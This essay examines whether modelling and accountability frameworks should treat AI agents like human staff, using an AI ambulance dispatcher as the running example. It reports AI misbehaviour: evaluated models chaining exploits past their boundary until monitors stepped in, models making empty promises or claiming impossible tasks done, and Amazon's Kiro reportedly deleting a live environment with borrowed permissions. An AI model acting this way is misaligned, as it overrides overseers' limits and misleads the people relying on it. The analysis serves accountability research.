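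Bresciani and colleagues simplified the case from a real project, and it illustrates the method without comparing it with another. The argument also assumes the kind of software Tropos was meant for, which has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so that a goal on the analyst's diagram could become a goal in the code. With an AI agent built on a language model, the gap between diagram and software is narrower in one respect, because a manager can write "an ambulance must reach every dying patient in time" in the agent's instructions, exactly as it appears on the diagram. But a programmer could not find that goal, or a rule for recalling ambulances, in the agent's weights, so the service still has to test whether the agent pursues the goal.

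### What the developer does not control

Yu warned against reading too much into the shared word "agent". In requirements engineering it refers to agents in the world, "most of which the software developer has no control over". A programmer who builds an autonomous agent has the hard task of creating its autonomy. People and organisations are already autonomous, and earlier modellers left this out only for simplicity. Calling an actor autonomous in i* means that the analyst should not rule out any behaviour. The actor's dependencies and interests suggest what it will do but do not guarantee it, so Yu advises planning for failure, for instance with a back-up for a system that monitors patients at home.

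An AI agent bought from a vendor blurs the contrast, because it is software that the ambulance service did not write and cannot fully predict. In Yu's view, a designer who controls all the software agents in a system can decide on technical grounds where one agent ends and the next begins. He thought the more complicated social notions might apply to software too if different designers and operators controlled the agents. By that reasoning, the service should model the AI dispatcher as cautiously as it would an outside contractor.

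Yu has since proposed extending the actor concept to suit such software. *Agent-Oriented Modeling for the Age of AI* sets out nine changes of outlook for requirements engineers, with a personal wellness app as the running example. One change is to leave the boundary between human and automated work open during the analysis, much like the STPA practice of describing roles first. The app might be better or worse than a friend at nudging a user to exercise, and Yu suggests finding out by trial.

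Yu expects a role and its occupant to differ. An AI may not fully meet the expectations in a role because it works on probabilities, and for people a role is often something to aspire to. If the analyst draws the role and its occupant in the same model, a mismatch appears as a dependency that nobody satisfies. Analysts can also sort occupants into classes, such as machines that learn and machines that don't.

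Several of the other changes give the actor attributes it originally lacked, so that it can learn through another actor, work to its own time frame, and act on values and emotions as well as goals. Yu means all of these to apply to people and machines alike. The time frame seems the most useful for dispatch. A dispatcher's role covers the next few minutes, but the person in it may also be thinking about the end of the shift or their career, and a modeller who drew only the role would miss that. The equivalent for an AI agent is less obvious. Emotions are harder to apply evenly. Yu includes them on the grounds that software recognises and triggers emotions in people and picks up human biases and emotions from what it learns, which is very different from a dispatcher being upset by the last call.

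Yu presents all this as a vision and leaves the design of an actual language for later. The wellness app illustrates the vision but does not test it. The added attributes could also undo some of the benefit of a common actor, since Yu pointed out earlier that a richer model takes more work to fill in and check.

### How a definition makes a program accountable

Ian Sommerville, a software engineer then at St Andrews, and his colleagues Lock and Storer preferred to describe organisations by their responsibilities. They worked with the agencies that respond to floods, nuclear accidents and other emergencies in Britain. Each service has its own command system, and no single authority runs them all. In *Information Requirements for Enterprise Systems* (2012), they define a responsibility as a duty, held by some agent, to achieve, maintain or avoid a given state while conforming to organisational,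 social and cultural norms. They add that a duty implies its holder "is accountable to some authority for their actions".

Their models contain responsibilities, agents and resources. An agent is anything that an organisation may assign a responsibility to. It can be a whole organisation such as the ambulance service, a person, a role, or a software system, and their example of a software system is an automated dispatcher for emergency vehicles. Neither definition is odd by itself. Together they have a consequence that Sommerville and colleagues do not discuss:

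1. Anyone or anything that holds a responsibility holds a duty.
2. Whatever holds a duty is accountable to some authority for its actions.
3. An automated dispatcher is an agent, so it may hold a responsibility.
4. Suppose the ambulance service gives it the responsibility of sending ambulances.
5. The automated dispatcher then holds a duty, by 1 and 4.
6. It is therefore accountable to some authority for its actions, by 2 and 5.

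The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the last line must also reject an earlier one. Rejecting line 2 would let a program have duties without answering for them, but then a responsibility would be little more than a task. Rejecting line 3 would keep the responsibility with the ambulance service and make the program something the service uses. The notation could represent this, because it already includes resources such as a geographical information system.

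A third possibility is to weaken the meaning of "accountable". Sommerville and colleagues derive a requirement that an emergency system keep transcripts of incoming radio messages, with times and sources, so that auditors can examine them if somebody reports a problem. A program can easily leave such a record, but explaining one's conduct and facing consequences takes more than a log. The definitions settle only by stipulation whether any program could do these things.

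Such a broad notion of agent lets Sommerville and colleagues check a plan for gaps. They modelled the evacuation of an area during a flood in north-west England in 2005. The police coordinated the evacuation and kept order, the fire service did search and rescue, the district council arranged transport, and the county council set up the reception centres. From the diagram, they found that the plan gave nobody the job of collecting information about the evacuees. The check works only if every holder of a duty appears on the diagram. If the analysts had left out software that performed duties, the diagram would have wrongly shown those duties as unassigned.

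Sommerville and colleagues also think that people find responsibilities easier to discuss than the goals in i* and similar languages. Professionals struggle to put their goals into words, many organisations have no coherent set of goals, and an individual's real goal may be promotion. Most people can say what they are responsible for, and it can be useful to learn that they disagree about what a responsibility includes. Sommerville and colleagues give the example of someone responsible for arranging university seminars, who may or may not think that this includes booking the room.

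Once an analyst knows the responsibilities, they can ask a standard set of questions about what information each holder needs, where it comes from, and what happens if it is missing, wrong, incomplete, late or early. For the flood, the analysts asked this about the list of schools, care homes and other premises whose occupants could not be expected to leave without help. If the list is unavailable, somebody has to check the premises in person and the evacuation takes longer. If it is inaccurate, vulnerable people may be left behind. The analysts therefore required the emergency system to keep its own copy, since the council's might be unavailable at night. These questions would be just as useful for an AI dispatcher as for a person.

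Sommerville and colleagues have used the method to model 300-page emergency plans, so it can handle real cases. They claim only that it is a good way to get people talking about requirements, not that it leads to better ones.

The check for holes can miss a problem when a program can hold a duty. The missing job in the flood plan was easy to see because no name appeared beside it. If the planners had written "evacuee database" there, the diagram would have looked complete, but a family whose grandmother was missing from the list would still have had nobody to complain to.

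### Scallops, door-closers and the symmetry principle

Sociologists argued about much the same issue, with higher philosophical stakes. Michel Callon and Bruno Latour were two of the founders of actor-network theory, which explains how science, technology and society develop by tracing networks of people and things. Other sociologists of science had already adopted a principle of symmetry, by which the same kinds of cause should explain true and false beliefs. Callon and Latour extended this principle, arguing that an analyst should also use the same terms for people and things, and should not decide beforehand which of them act.

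Callon's best-known case is a project by three marine biologists to restock the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. The project required fishermen to leave the young scallops alone and scallop larvae to attach to collectors in the water. Callon described both the fishermen and the larvae as parties whose cooperation the biologists had to win, and both eventually failed to cooperate.

Latour wrote about the mechanical door-closer, which does the work of a porter. According to a summary of his argument, people design such artefacts to replace human action and to constrain what other people do. A door-closer with a strong spring makes everyone hurry through, which is hard on anyone carrying a large parcel. Dispatch software can constrain people in the same way, even if it has no intelligence. If a form won't let a dispatcher continue without a house number, it holds up a caller standing in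 a field, just as an obstinate clerk would.

Collins and Yearley (1992) objected in *Epistemological chicken* that this gave up what the sociology of science had gained. Sociologists had learned to study how scientists come to agree without relying on the scientists' own account of nature. If scallops are among the actors, somebody has to report what the scallops did. A sociologist can rely on the biologists, and so accept their authority again without examining it, or can attempt the biology as an amateur and do it badly. Sociologists face the same problem with machines, where the engineers have the expertise. On this view, the apparently radical symmetry leads back to old-fashioned accounts in which nature and technology determine what happens in society.

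In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Callon and Latour (1992) acknowledge and reject the charge, which they summarise as bringing back "naturalism and technical determinism". They reply that Collins and Yearley still assume a fixed division between nature and society and merely prefer to explain everything from the social side. Callon and Latour want to study how people come to draw that division, so they cannot start from it. They leave open whether people and artefacts are the same or radically different, and want a vocabulary that leaves it open too.

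The reply answers the charge of determinism better than it answers the practical difficulty. An analyst who writes that the dispatch software "refused" a call has to know what the software did, and may have only the vendor's account of it. Using the same vocabulary for people and software doesn't help the analyst decide whether to believe the vendor. I think Collins and Yearley's worry is a good reason for an inquiry to obtain the logs itself, but not much of a reason to leave the software out of the analysis.

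### Useful descriptions and true ones

Yu claims that describing people and programs in the same terms helps an analyst, but he does not claim that the terms are true of both. He writes that a modeller may attribute goals and beliefs to something if this is a useful way to describe and analyse it, even if it turns out to be software that contains no representation of a goal. Showing that a program has no wishes would therefore not refute an i* diagram of it. In his later proposal he adds that machines embody the intentions of their designers, but those intentions still belong to the designers.

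Actor-network theory can also work with a "minimal" notion of agency, which a review on The Society Pages quotes from the scholar Sayes. Anything that makes a difference to another entity or to a network has agency in this sense, including a dispatcher, a door-closer and a flat battery. The notion helps an analyst make sure that nothing important is overlooked, but it is too broad to imply anything about whether an actor has goals, understands a rule or can answer for what it did.

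Actor-network theory is more open to objection when it is read as a claim about what exists. In *Disassembling Actor-Network Theory*, Elder-Vass criticises its picture of reality from the standpoint of critical realism, which holds that things have causal powers of their own that emerge from their parts and structure. If critical realism is right, a person and a program could have the same effect on an ambulance service through quite different powers. An analyst could accept this and still use one symbol for both.

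The two claims therefore need different evidence. The missing duty in the flood plan supports the first, because the model helped somebody find that fault. Such discoveries have no bearing on the second, however many there are. But Sommerville and colleagues' definition of responsibility commits them to an instance of the second, because "accountable to some authority" describes a relation that either exists or doesn't. Anyone who assigns a duty to an "automated dispatcher" ought to be able to name that authority and say what it could do to the dispatcher, as one can for a human.

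## The argument for modelling people and software as different kinds

Munindar Singh and Amit Chopra study systems in which independent parties interact through software. They call people and organisations "principals", reserve the word "agent" for software, and would never assign a duty to an automated dispatcher. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) describes agents as software that helps principals. Yu and Sommerville used "agent" for people as well.

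The division between people and software depends on autonomy and accountability rather than ability. In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh define a principal, broadly, as an entity the law treats as a person. A principal is autonomous, so it can act as it pleases and even break a promise. It is also accountable, because anyone with a legitimate expectation of it has the standing to demand an explanation. They think this accountability makes the autonomy acceptable. Software has neither property. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (Chopra and Singh, 2012) points out that a patient can sue a surgeon or a hospital but not an operating table.

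### A commitment to a hospital

In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh defines a norm as a legitimate expectation that one principal has of another, and gives every norm five parts. The subject is the principal whose conduct the norm concerns, and the object is the other principal. The context is the organisation in which the norm holds, and this organisation may hear complaints about the norm. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what should then happen.

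Suppose the ambulance service promises a hospital that whenever a crew sets off there with a patient in danger of death, the service will warn the emergency department within two minutes. This is a commitment, which one can write as

C(service, hospital, crew sets off, hospital warned).

The service is the debtor and the hospital is the creditor. The formula leaves out the context, which might be a regional health authority that both belong to. The dispatcher is not in the formula either, so a person might send the warnings on Monday night and an AI agent on Tuesday night, and the hospital would have the same claim against the service both times.

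Singh decides by logic alone whether a commitment has been kept, from whether its antecedent and consequent are true when it ends.

| Crew set off with a patient in danger of death | Hospital warned in time | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither satisfied nor violated |
| No | Yes | Satisfied |
| Yes | No | Violated |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied |

The second row is a false alarm. The hospital clears a resuscitation room and nobody arrives, but the service has still kept its promise to send warnings, which is a practical commitment. The hospital would have grounds for complaint only if the service had also made what Chopra and Singh call a dialectical commitment, in which a principal vouches for the truth of a claim. Here the claim would be that whenever the service sends a warning, a patient in danger of death is on the way. An AI dispatcher that warned the hospital about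 every patient, to be safe, would keep the practical commitment but might break the dialectical one several times a night.

Singh describes four other types of norm: authorisations, prohibitions, sanctions and powers. The hospital might authorise the service to see how many beds are free and prohibit it from passing the figures on. A sanction specifies what the hospital may do if the service passes them on anyway. A power is the ability to change norms by saying so, as when the hospital announces that it will take no more ambulances for an hour.

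An agent can have the power to do something it isn't permitted to do. In Singh's example, a system administrator is forbidden to create an account without approval but can still create one, and the account works until somebody revokes it. Similarly, if a hospital treats every message on a certain channel as binding on the dispatch service, an AI dispatcher with access to that channel could commit the service to things its managers have ruled out.

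Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, teaches students that a norm must be violable, whereas engineers try to make many safety constraints impossible to break. A principal may have a good reason to violate a norm, and others can judge that reason from the account it gives afterwards. Chopra and Singh mention a nurse who gives a drug without authorisation in an emergency, saves the patient and perhaps deserves a reward. They therefore keep accountability separate from punishment.

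### Errors the division prevents

A debtor may delegate a commitment to another principal. If the ambulance service had a private company send the warnings over a holiday weekend, the company would become liable, and the service's own commitment would be suspended until the weekend ended or the company failed. If the service instead bought an AI agent to send the warnings, the change might look much the same from the control room, but no new party would become liable. A manager who says the AI is now responsible for the warnings has mistaken the use of a tool for delegation. The vendor is a principal, so it could become liable, but only by making its own commitment.

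Chopra and Singh apply the division to a published study of how a 501-bed hospital moved patients from its emergency department to its neurosciences department. Two of the study's ten problems involved information not reaching the people who needed it. Nurses often failed to report free beds, sometimes because doing so near the end of a shift would give them an hour of tedious work. The medical records software did not notify nurses when a doctor had ordered a transfer, so they had to keep checking.

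Chopra and Singh treat the two problems differently, although a uniform model could show both as an actor that does not pass on information it has. The neurosciences department commits to the hospital to report each bed as soon as it is free. For the transfer orders, the company or department that operates the software makes the commitment and must then configure the software to send the notices. In their diagram, the software has users and a manager but no commitments.

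An STPA analyst would probably also have spotted the missing notices and written a requirement for the software to send them. But the hospital would not know from that requirement whom to complain to if the notices stopped after an update. Separating people from software would also expose the gap that an "evacuee database" could have hidden in the flood plan, because a duty assigned only to a program would be recorded as having no one responsible for it.

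Chopra and Singh's remedies have not been put into practice, and they acknowledge that all ten problems could still occur, since nobody can force an autonomous principal to keep a commitment. One remedy, in which the hospital gives each employee the power to decline work beyond their capacity, would apply only to people. A human dispatcher with this power could refuse another call and explain why. If an AI agent has the job, somebody at the service has to decide beforehand how many calls it may take at once and take responsibility for that limit.

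A similar problem arises when nobody is responsible for following a rule. A specification might require that a doctor's list of free appointments come after the patient's request for an appointment. Chopra and Singh ask whether, if the list comes first, the doctor is at fault for not waiting or the patient is at fault for not asking. They propose that one of the two commit to the order of events.

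Chopra and Singh also criticise i* and Tropos for treating people and software alike. In Yu's example, a meeting organiser depends on the participants to attend, but a participant who never agreed to come owes nobody an explanation. A hospital might come to rely on warnings that the ambulance service sends out of courtesy. An i* diagram would show this dependency whether or not the service had promised anything. The criticism is fair, but a diagram of commitments alone would not show that the hospital relies on something nobody has promised, which is also useful to know.

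Software that makes promises of its own adds to the confusion. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Without tools or information about what they could do later, four small open models promised something impossible, or claimed to have done it, in 45.9% of replies. A frontier model did so in 4.4%. The researchers' definition of commitment comes partly from Singh, but they make the AI agent the debtor. Under that definition, a promise that "a colleague will call you back" is merely empty if the agent cannot arrange the call. If only principals could be debtors, one would also have to ask whether the company that runs the agent now owes the customer a call.

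### Fitts's list and its critics

Human-factors researchers drew their own distinction between people and machines by comparing what each does well. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report on air traffic control, a job with some resemblance to ambulance dispatch. In it, Henneman, Frick and colleagues compared people with the machines of the day, and the comparison became known as Fitts's list.

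| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
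| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts's list suggests dividing a job into functions and giving each one to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. HFES, the professional society for human factors, describes a procedure of this sort, in which engineering psychologists work backwards from the system's goal to the functions it requires, then predict whether automation or a person would perform each more reliably and cheaply. For the dispatcher's job, a designer who followed the list would have a machine calculate which ambulance is nearest and a person judge whether a caller who says "it's probably nothing" is having a heart attack.

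Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that people and machines are complementary, not comparable. To compare them, an engineer has to describe both in the same terms, and the available terms, such as speed, accuracy and force, suit machines. A person described this way looks like a rather poor machine. Once engineers can describe a function completely in such terms, they can usually build something that performs it better than a person. The comparison then always favours the machine, and people are left with the tasks nobody has yet worked out how to automate. Jordan thought that people are flexible but inconsistent, that machines are the opposite, and that designers should ask how the two can do a task together.

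Jordan's objection also applies to part of the uniform model, which describes a pilot as having a "control algorithm", a term that suits a machine. Leveson's list of differences between people and software shows that she knew about this problem, but she kept the shared terms because she was looking for unsafe commands, not comparing how well people and software perform.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the practice of substituting people and machines for each other function by function. (MABA-MABA stands for "Men-Are-Better-At/Machines-Are-Better-At".) They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative. It transforms what people do and makes them adapt their skills and routines, so a table assigning each function to a person or a machine cannot capture these effects. They would rather ask how people and machines can be made to "get along together".

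Suppose an AI agent takes over the dispatcher's job and performs exactly the same functions. Crews who used to mention over the radio that a bridge was closed, or that they were exhausted, might stop because they have nobody to chat to. A nurse who used to ring the dispatcher to ask how bad a patient was might now ring the crew and interrupt the patient's treatment. The analysts did not include these conversations in the dispatcher's role, so the role would look unchanged.

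This is a stronger objection to the uniform model than anything in Fitts's list. The dispatcher's table of unsafe control actions lists the same actions whoever holds the role. If Dekker and Woods are right, analysts should still look for new entries when an AI agent takes over, because the people around the dispatcher will have changed how they work. STPA can represent the nurse's call to the crew once the analysts think of it. They would be wrong to assume that the old control structure still holds because the role has kept its name.

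### Roles for language models

Developers often tell a language model that it is a dispatcher, a planner or a reviewer, and have several models negotiate with each other. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that assigning these roles does not make the models parties to commitments. The models coordinate under protocols that people designed, and the commitments remain with people.

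The argument draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means making a commitment that others can challenge. If a human dispatcher tells a hospital that a patient will arrive in six minutes, a nurse can ask how the dispatcher knows, hold them to the answer, and trust them less next time if it was wrong. Brandom calls this tracking of one another's commitments scorekeeping. Fenoglio maintains that with a language model, only people keep score. They decide whether the output is correct and answer for acting on it, and the output has no standing until someone takes it up.

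Fenoglio thinks more capable models would not change this, but would make it easier to forget. The criterion is whether the system occupies a position in which others can challenge and sanction it, and in which it bears the consequences. Behavioural tests cannot establish that. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position, so the claim might stop being true if human practice changed, though not because models improved.

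Other philosophical arguments appeal to internal properties that the software lacks. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concludes that language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility because they lack intentionality and commitment of their own, although people can still judge their outputs. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between taking part in norms, which requires experience, intentionality and accountability, and being used by people in their normative practices.

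These arguments draw the line in a different place from Singh and Chopra. An ambulance service has no experiences beyond those of its staff, yet it is a principal and can owe a hospital a warning. Anyone who makes experience a condition of taking part in norms has to explain how organisations qualify. Organisations fit Fenoglio's test more easily, because others can challenge and sanction a company. But companies acquired that position through law and custom, which makes it harder to argue that software never could.

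### The reply from the uniform model

Defenders of the uniform model can answer that a fixed division goes out of date as software gains abilities. Fitts's list credited people with recognising patterns and improvising, but software now recognises speech and images, and an AI agent can improvise when a plan fails. Jordan described people as flexible and inconsistent and machines as the opposite, yet an AI agent is often flexible and inconsistent too. One of Fitts's entries for machines still fits rather well, since an AI agent that starts each shift with an empty context does store information briefly and then erase it completely.

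An analyst who built the 1951 list into a model of the dispatch centre would have to keep revising the model. Yu avoids this by not deciding in advance which work is automated.

The reply is much less effective against Singh and Chopra. They could accept that an AI agent dispatches ambulances better than any person and still deny that it can make a commitment, just as a calculator that is good at arithmetic is not liable for a tax return. Their division would become outdated if the law or other institutions changed, or if software became able to take part in accountability itself, as Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose in *Designing for Accountable Agents*. Current practice still relies on something close to the division. According to *MPAC* (2026), the two protocols on which the AI agent industry is building assume that a single person, team or organisation is accountable for all the agents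 in an interaction. *MPAC* offers another protocol for agents with different principals. An ambulance service and a hospital would need such a protocol if their agents dealt with each other directly.

Dekker and Woods's objection also survives. Better software can change the work around it at least as much as worse software does.

A more serious reply is that the division can hide the software's part in causing an accident. Chopra and Singh exclude beliefs, goals and other internal matters from the specification of a system because outsiders cannot check them. The hospital can check whether it received a warning, but not what the dispatcher believed. An AI dispatcher is internal to the ambulance service in this sense. If a warning never arrives, the model shows that the service violated its commitment, but not whether the AI dispatcher contributed to the failure. An inquiry that stopped there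 would repeat the mistake of "pilot error" by blaming the organisation instead of the pilot.

Fenoglio discusses an incident that OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face reported in July 2026, in which software acted in a way its designers had not foreseen. Models in an evaluation chained together exploits to pursue a narrow benchmark objective, and went beyond their intended boundary before the people monitoring them intervened. Fenoglio attributes this to human design, because people had set the objective, the permissions and the boundary. That may settle who is responsible for the incident, but it doesn't explain why the models found that route, which an engineer would need to know to close off others like it.

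An experiment on cancelled promises shows how much a diagram of principals can leave out. In Singh's scheme, the creditor can release the debtor from a commitment, so the hospital, as creditor, may tell the ambulance service that it need not send a warning, but a passing crew may not. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in a simulated team chat, gave each a promise to keep, and had someone cancel it. With no written policy on who could cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague without the right to cancel told it to. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake in 69% of runs, keeping the promise after the person it was owed to had cancelled it.

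Wei and colleagues then added a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel, which largely corrected the larger model's fault but not the smaller one's. The diagram of the ambulance service's commitment to the hospital would be the same whichever model the service used as its dispatcher. The hospital could complain to the service in either case, but the service could not promise an effective remedy without knowing which fault the model had.

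## Can a software agent be held to account?

If an ambulance service failed to warn a hospital about a dying patient, the hospital could demand an explanation, and the service would want one from its dispatcher. A human dispatcher can attend a hearing, but Chopra and Singh would say that an AI agent cannot, because under their definition only principals owe anyone an explanation. But hearings serve several purposes, and an AI agent may be able to help with some of them.

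Accountability has no settled definition. Cranefield and Oren cite a review that found 113 different conceptions of it in 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. They find a minimal consensus in the work of Schillemans, who divides the process into three phases. In the information phase, one party reports its conduct to another. In the debating phase, the second party asks questions and the first defends what it did. In the judgment phase, the second party reaches a conclusion and decides on any sanction.

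The process can serve control, learning and redress. It serves control because a dispatcher who expects to answer for a bad recall has a reason to avoid one. If the hearing brings out what went wrong, the dispatcher and others in the same job can learn from it. Redress may mean correcting the error or compensating the victim. Cranefield and Oren take control and learning from Bovens, a scholar of public accountability, who also mentions preventing concentrations of power. They think preventing such concentrations matters less for software than for governments, though it could matter a good deal if one vendor's agent ran every dispatch desk in a country.

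### Robots that explain themselves

Most researchers in this area ask how people can keep AI systems under control and work out who was responsible for a failure. Cranefield and Oren want software agents themselves to give accounts of their conduct and demand accounts from others. Their example is an imaginary earthquake in which robots from several countries work under a human operator.

A robot carrying supplies arrives hours late, and the wounded people waiting for it get much worse. The operator asks why it did not take the direct route. The robot answers that a rescue robot was in the way, and the rescue robot confirms that it was on a more urgent job. The longer route turned out to have an obstacle that was not on the map, so the operator asks why the supply robot did not request a new aerial survey. Its rules allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two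 hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for earthquakes and sends a large drone with the supplies.

This exchange goes through all three phases and produces some learning and redress without punishing anybody. The human operator later gets the same treatment as the robots. To fit in more survey flights, the operator had postponed the mapping drones' maintenance, and several of the drones stopped working. A supervisor finds that the operator should have consulted a technician, and requires it in future.

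An AI dispatcher could take part in much the same way. If it sent a crew to a locked entrance, it could report that its map showed the entrance as open, and the service could correct the map. It could also ask the hospital's software why a ward listed as having free beds had none. But an agent that demands accounts also has to judge when one is worth demanding. Cranefield and Oren imagine a taxi that reaches the airport 31 minutes late. An inquiry would probably take more effort than it was worth, unless the passenger had missed an expensive flight.

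Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda but have not built such agents. The problems they leave open include what an agent should record, how to shorten the record for a person who cannot read all of it, and how to tell whether an account soundly explains what the agent did. The earthquake robots can explain their actions soundly because they follow explicit rules and can quote the one that applied. An AI agent built on a language model can also quote a rule from its instructions, but this does not prove that the rule determined its action.

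### Logs and explanations

An "account" can mean a story that justifies someone's conduct or a set of financial figures. Cranefield and Oren draw on a history by Day and Klein, who trace political accountability to ancient Athens, where officials had to justify their conduct to an assembly ten times a year. Those who failed to persuade it could face exile or death. Managerial accountability grew out of auditing the books of a steward who ran somebody's estate and had to keep accurate figures.

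An AI dispatcher could give a good account of what it did, because software can log every call, tool use and command, with times, far more completely than a person could remember them. But the log may not contain the reason for a command. If a manager asks why the agent recalled Ambulance 4, the language model generates an answer from the text in its context, much as it would generate any other text. The answer may describe what actually led to the recall, or only something that would have been a good reason. People also invent reasons afterwards, sometimes without realising it.

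Replaying a call with one detail changed, which works for an AI agent but not for a person, can also test an explanation. Suppose the agent explains that it recalled the ambulance because the caller mentioned that the patient was sitting up. The service could replay the call 100 times with that sentence and 100 times without it. It would be comparing

P(recall | c; w) with P(recall | c′; w),

where w and c are, as before, the agent's weights and its original context, and c′ is the context without the sentence. If the agent recalls the ambulance 90 times with the sentence and 10 times without it, the explanation has some support. If it does so 90 times in both cases, the sentence probably made no difference.

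The test can still miss a real reason. The caller may also have mentioned that the patient was talking, and either remark might have been enough for a recall. Removing only one would then leave the decision unchanged. The test also needs the model's weights and the context from that night, and the vendor may have replaced the model since. A service that wants to check explanations would have to require the vendor to keep the weights and the context.

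Cranefield and Oren report that Fox, who studied public institutions, distinguished soft from hard accountability. An institution has the soft form if it must answer questions, and the hard form if somebody can also impose sanctions or compensation. With good logs and explanations that people can test, an AI dispatcher could probably have the soft form.

### What a sanction could change

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that anyone who takes part in a system of rewards and punishments must respond to penalties. Officials do because they value their rank, their family's security and their limited lifespan. They also give up much of their discretion in return for secure jobs and little personal blame, provided that they follow the rules. An AI agent has no job to lose and nothing to gain from such a bargain.

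Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to devote more resources to the goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. This is plausible for an agent designed to minimise explicit penalties, because a sanction can be one of them. An AI agent built on a language model may not minimise penalties in this way. A sanction can affect its behaviour only by changing its context or its weights.

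A manager could change the context by adding a warning that another bad recall will get the agent switched off. The warning might make the agent more careful, or make it refuse recalls that it ought to make. A plain request to take more care might work just as well. Retraining changes the weights, and developers do use something like penalties in training when they make low-scoring outputs less likely. But retraining is closer to repair than to punishment, because a developer does not need to find the agent at fault first, and might retrain it after an accident in which it had done nothing wrong.

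Sanctions also affect people who only hear about them. As Bovens points out, a public hearing teaches others in similar positions what is expected of them. If copies of one AI agent ran forty dispatch desks, there would be no colleagues to learn from the hearing, but one update could correct all forty copies. An AI agent might therefore be harder to deter than a person, but quicker to improve once somebody had found the fault.

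A software agent's indifference to penalties may even be an advantage. Cranefield and Oren cite March and Olsen's observation that people who expect to answer for their conduct become more cautious about change and pay more attention to irrelevant matters. For example, a dispatcher who has just been through an inquiry might send ambulances to callers with only minor symptoms.

Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears, and they blame such arrangements on the people who design the technology and the institution. They do not want public bodies to avoid AI, but they want them to keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure that the people who work with an AI system can verify that it functions correctly.

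### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in part of mainland China. The service shows customers what they are spending with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's four sources described a 13-hour interruption, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

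Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* reports that, according to employees, AWS treated its AI tools as part of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, so the AI tool Kiro could also go ahead without it.

Amazon disputed the report. It blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said that any developer tool, or a person acting manually, could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also denied that a second event had affected AWS, telling GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

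Much of what the two sides say about the December outage could be true together. The engineer may have had too broad a role, and Kiro may have used it to delete the environment. The dispute is mainly about which of these facts explains the outage. Leaving out other causes, one can write

P(outage) = P(broad role) × P(deletion | broad role, occupant),

where "deletion" means deleting an environment that customers are using. If a person could have done the same thing, the last factor is above zero for people. It does not follow that it is as large for people as for Kiro. An engineer with the same permissions might have thought about the customers, or about explaining the deletion to a manager the next morning, and tried something less drastic. One would have to compare how often people and Kiro delete live environments when they are able to, and neither side's account includes such a comparison.

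Amazon's explanation treats the person and the AI agent as interchangeable, since it attributes the problem to a fault in the role that would have existed whoever held it. The employees' account suggests that treating them as interchangeable was part of the problem. A company may give experienced engineers broad permissions partly because the engineers know they will have to answer for any misuse. An AI agent given the same permissions does not have that reason for restraint.

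Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use, and described this as learning from the incident. The safeguard makes sense on either account. If the fault was a role that let its holder act alone, a reviewer limits what any holder can do, whether human or AI. If the fault was that Kiro acted without a person's judgement, a human reviewer supplies that judgement and can answer for the decision. But The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Another AI agent might be an acceptable reviewer on the first account, but on the second it would leave the original problem in place.

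A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference to AI disappeared before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting a user error have too broad an effect.

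That may fairly describe why the damage spread, but as an explanation of the error, it leaves out the tool's part in turning an old wiki page into advice that an engineer believed. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the company's response as additional reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

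### Whom people blame

Amazon's explanations of both incidents include an error by the user. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that people are often blamed for the failures of automated systems they barely control. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone because taking the blame protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

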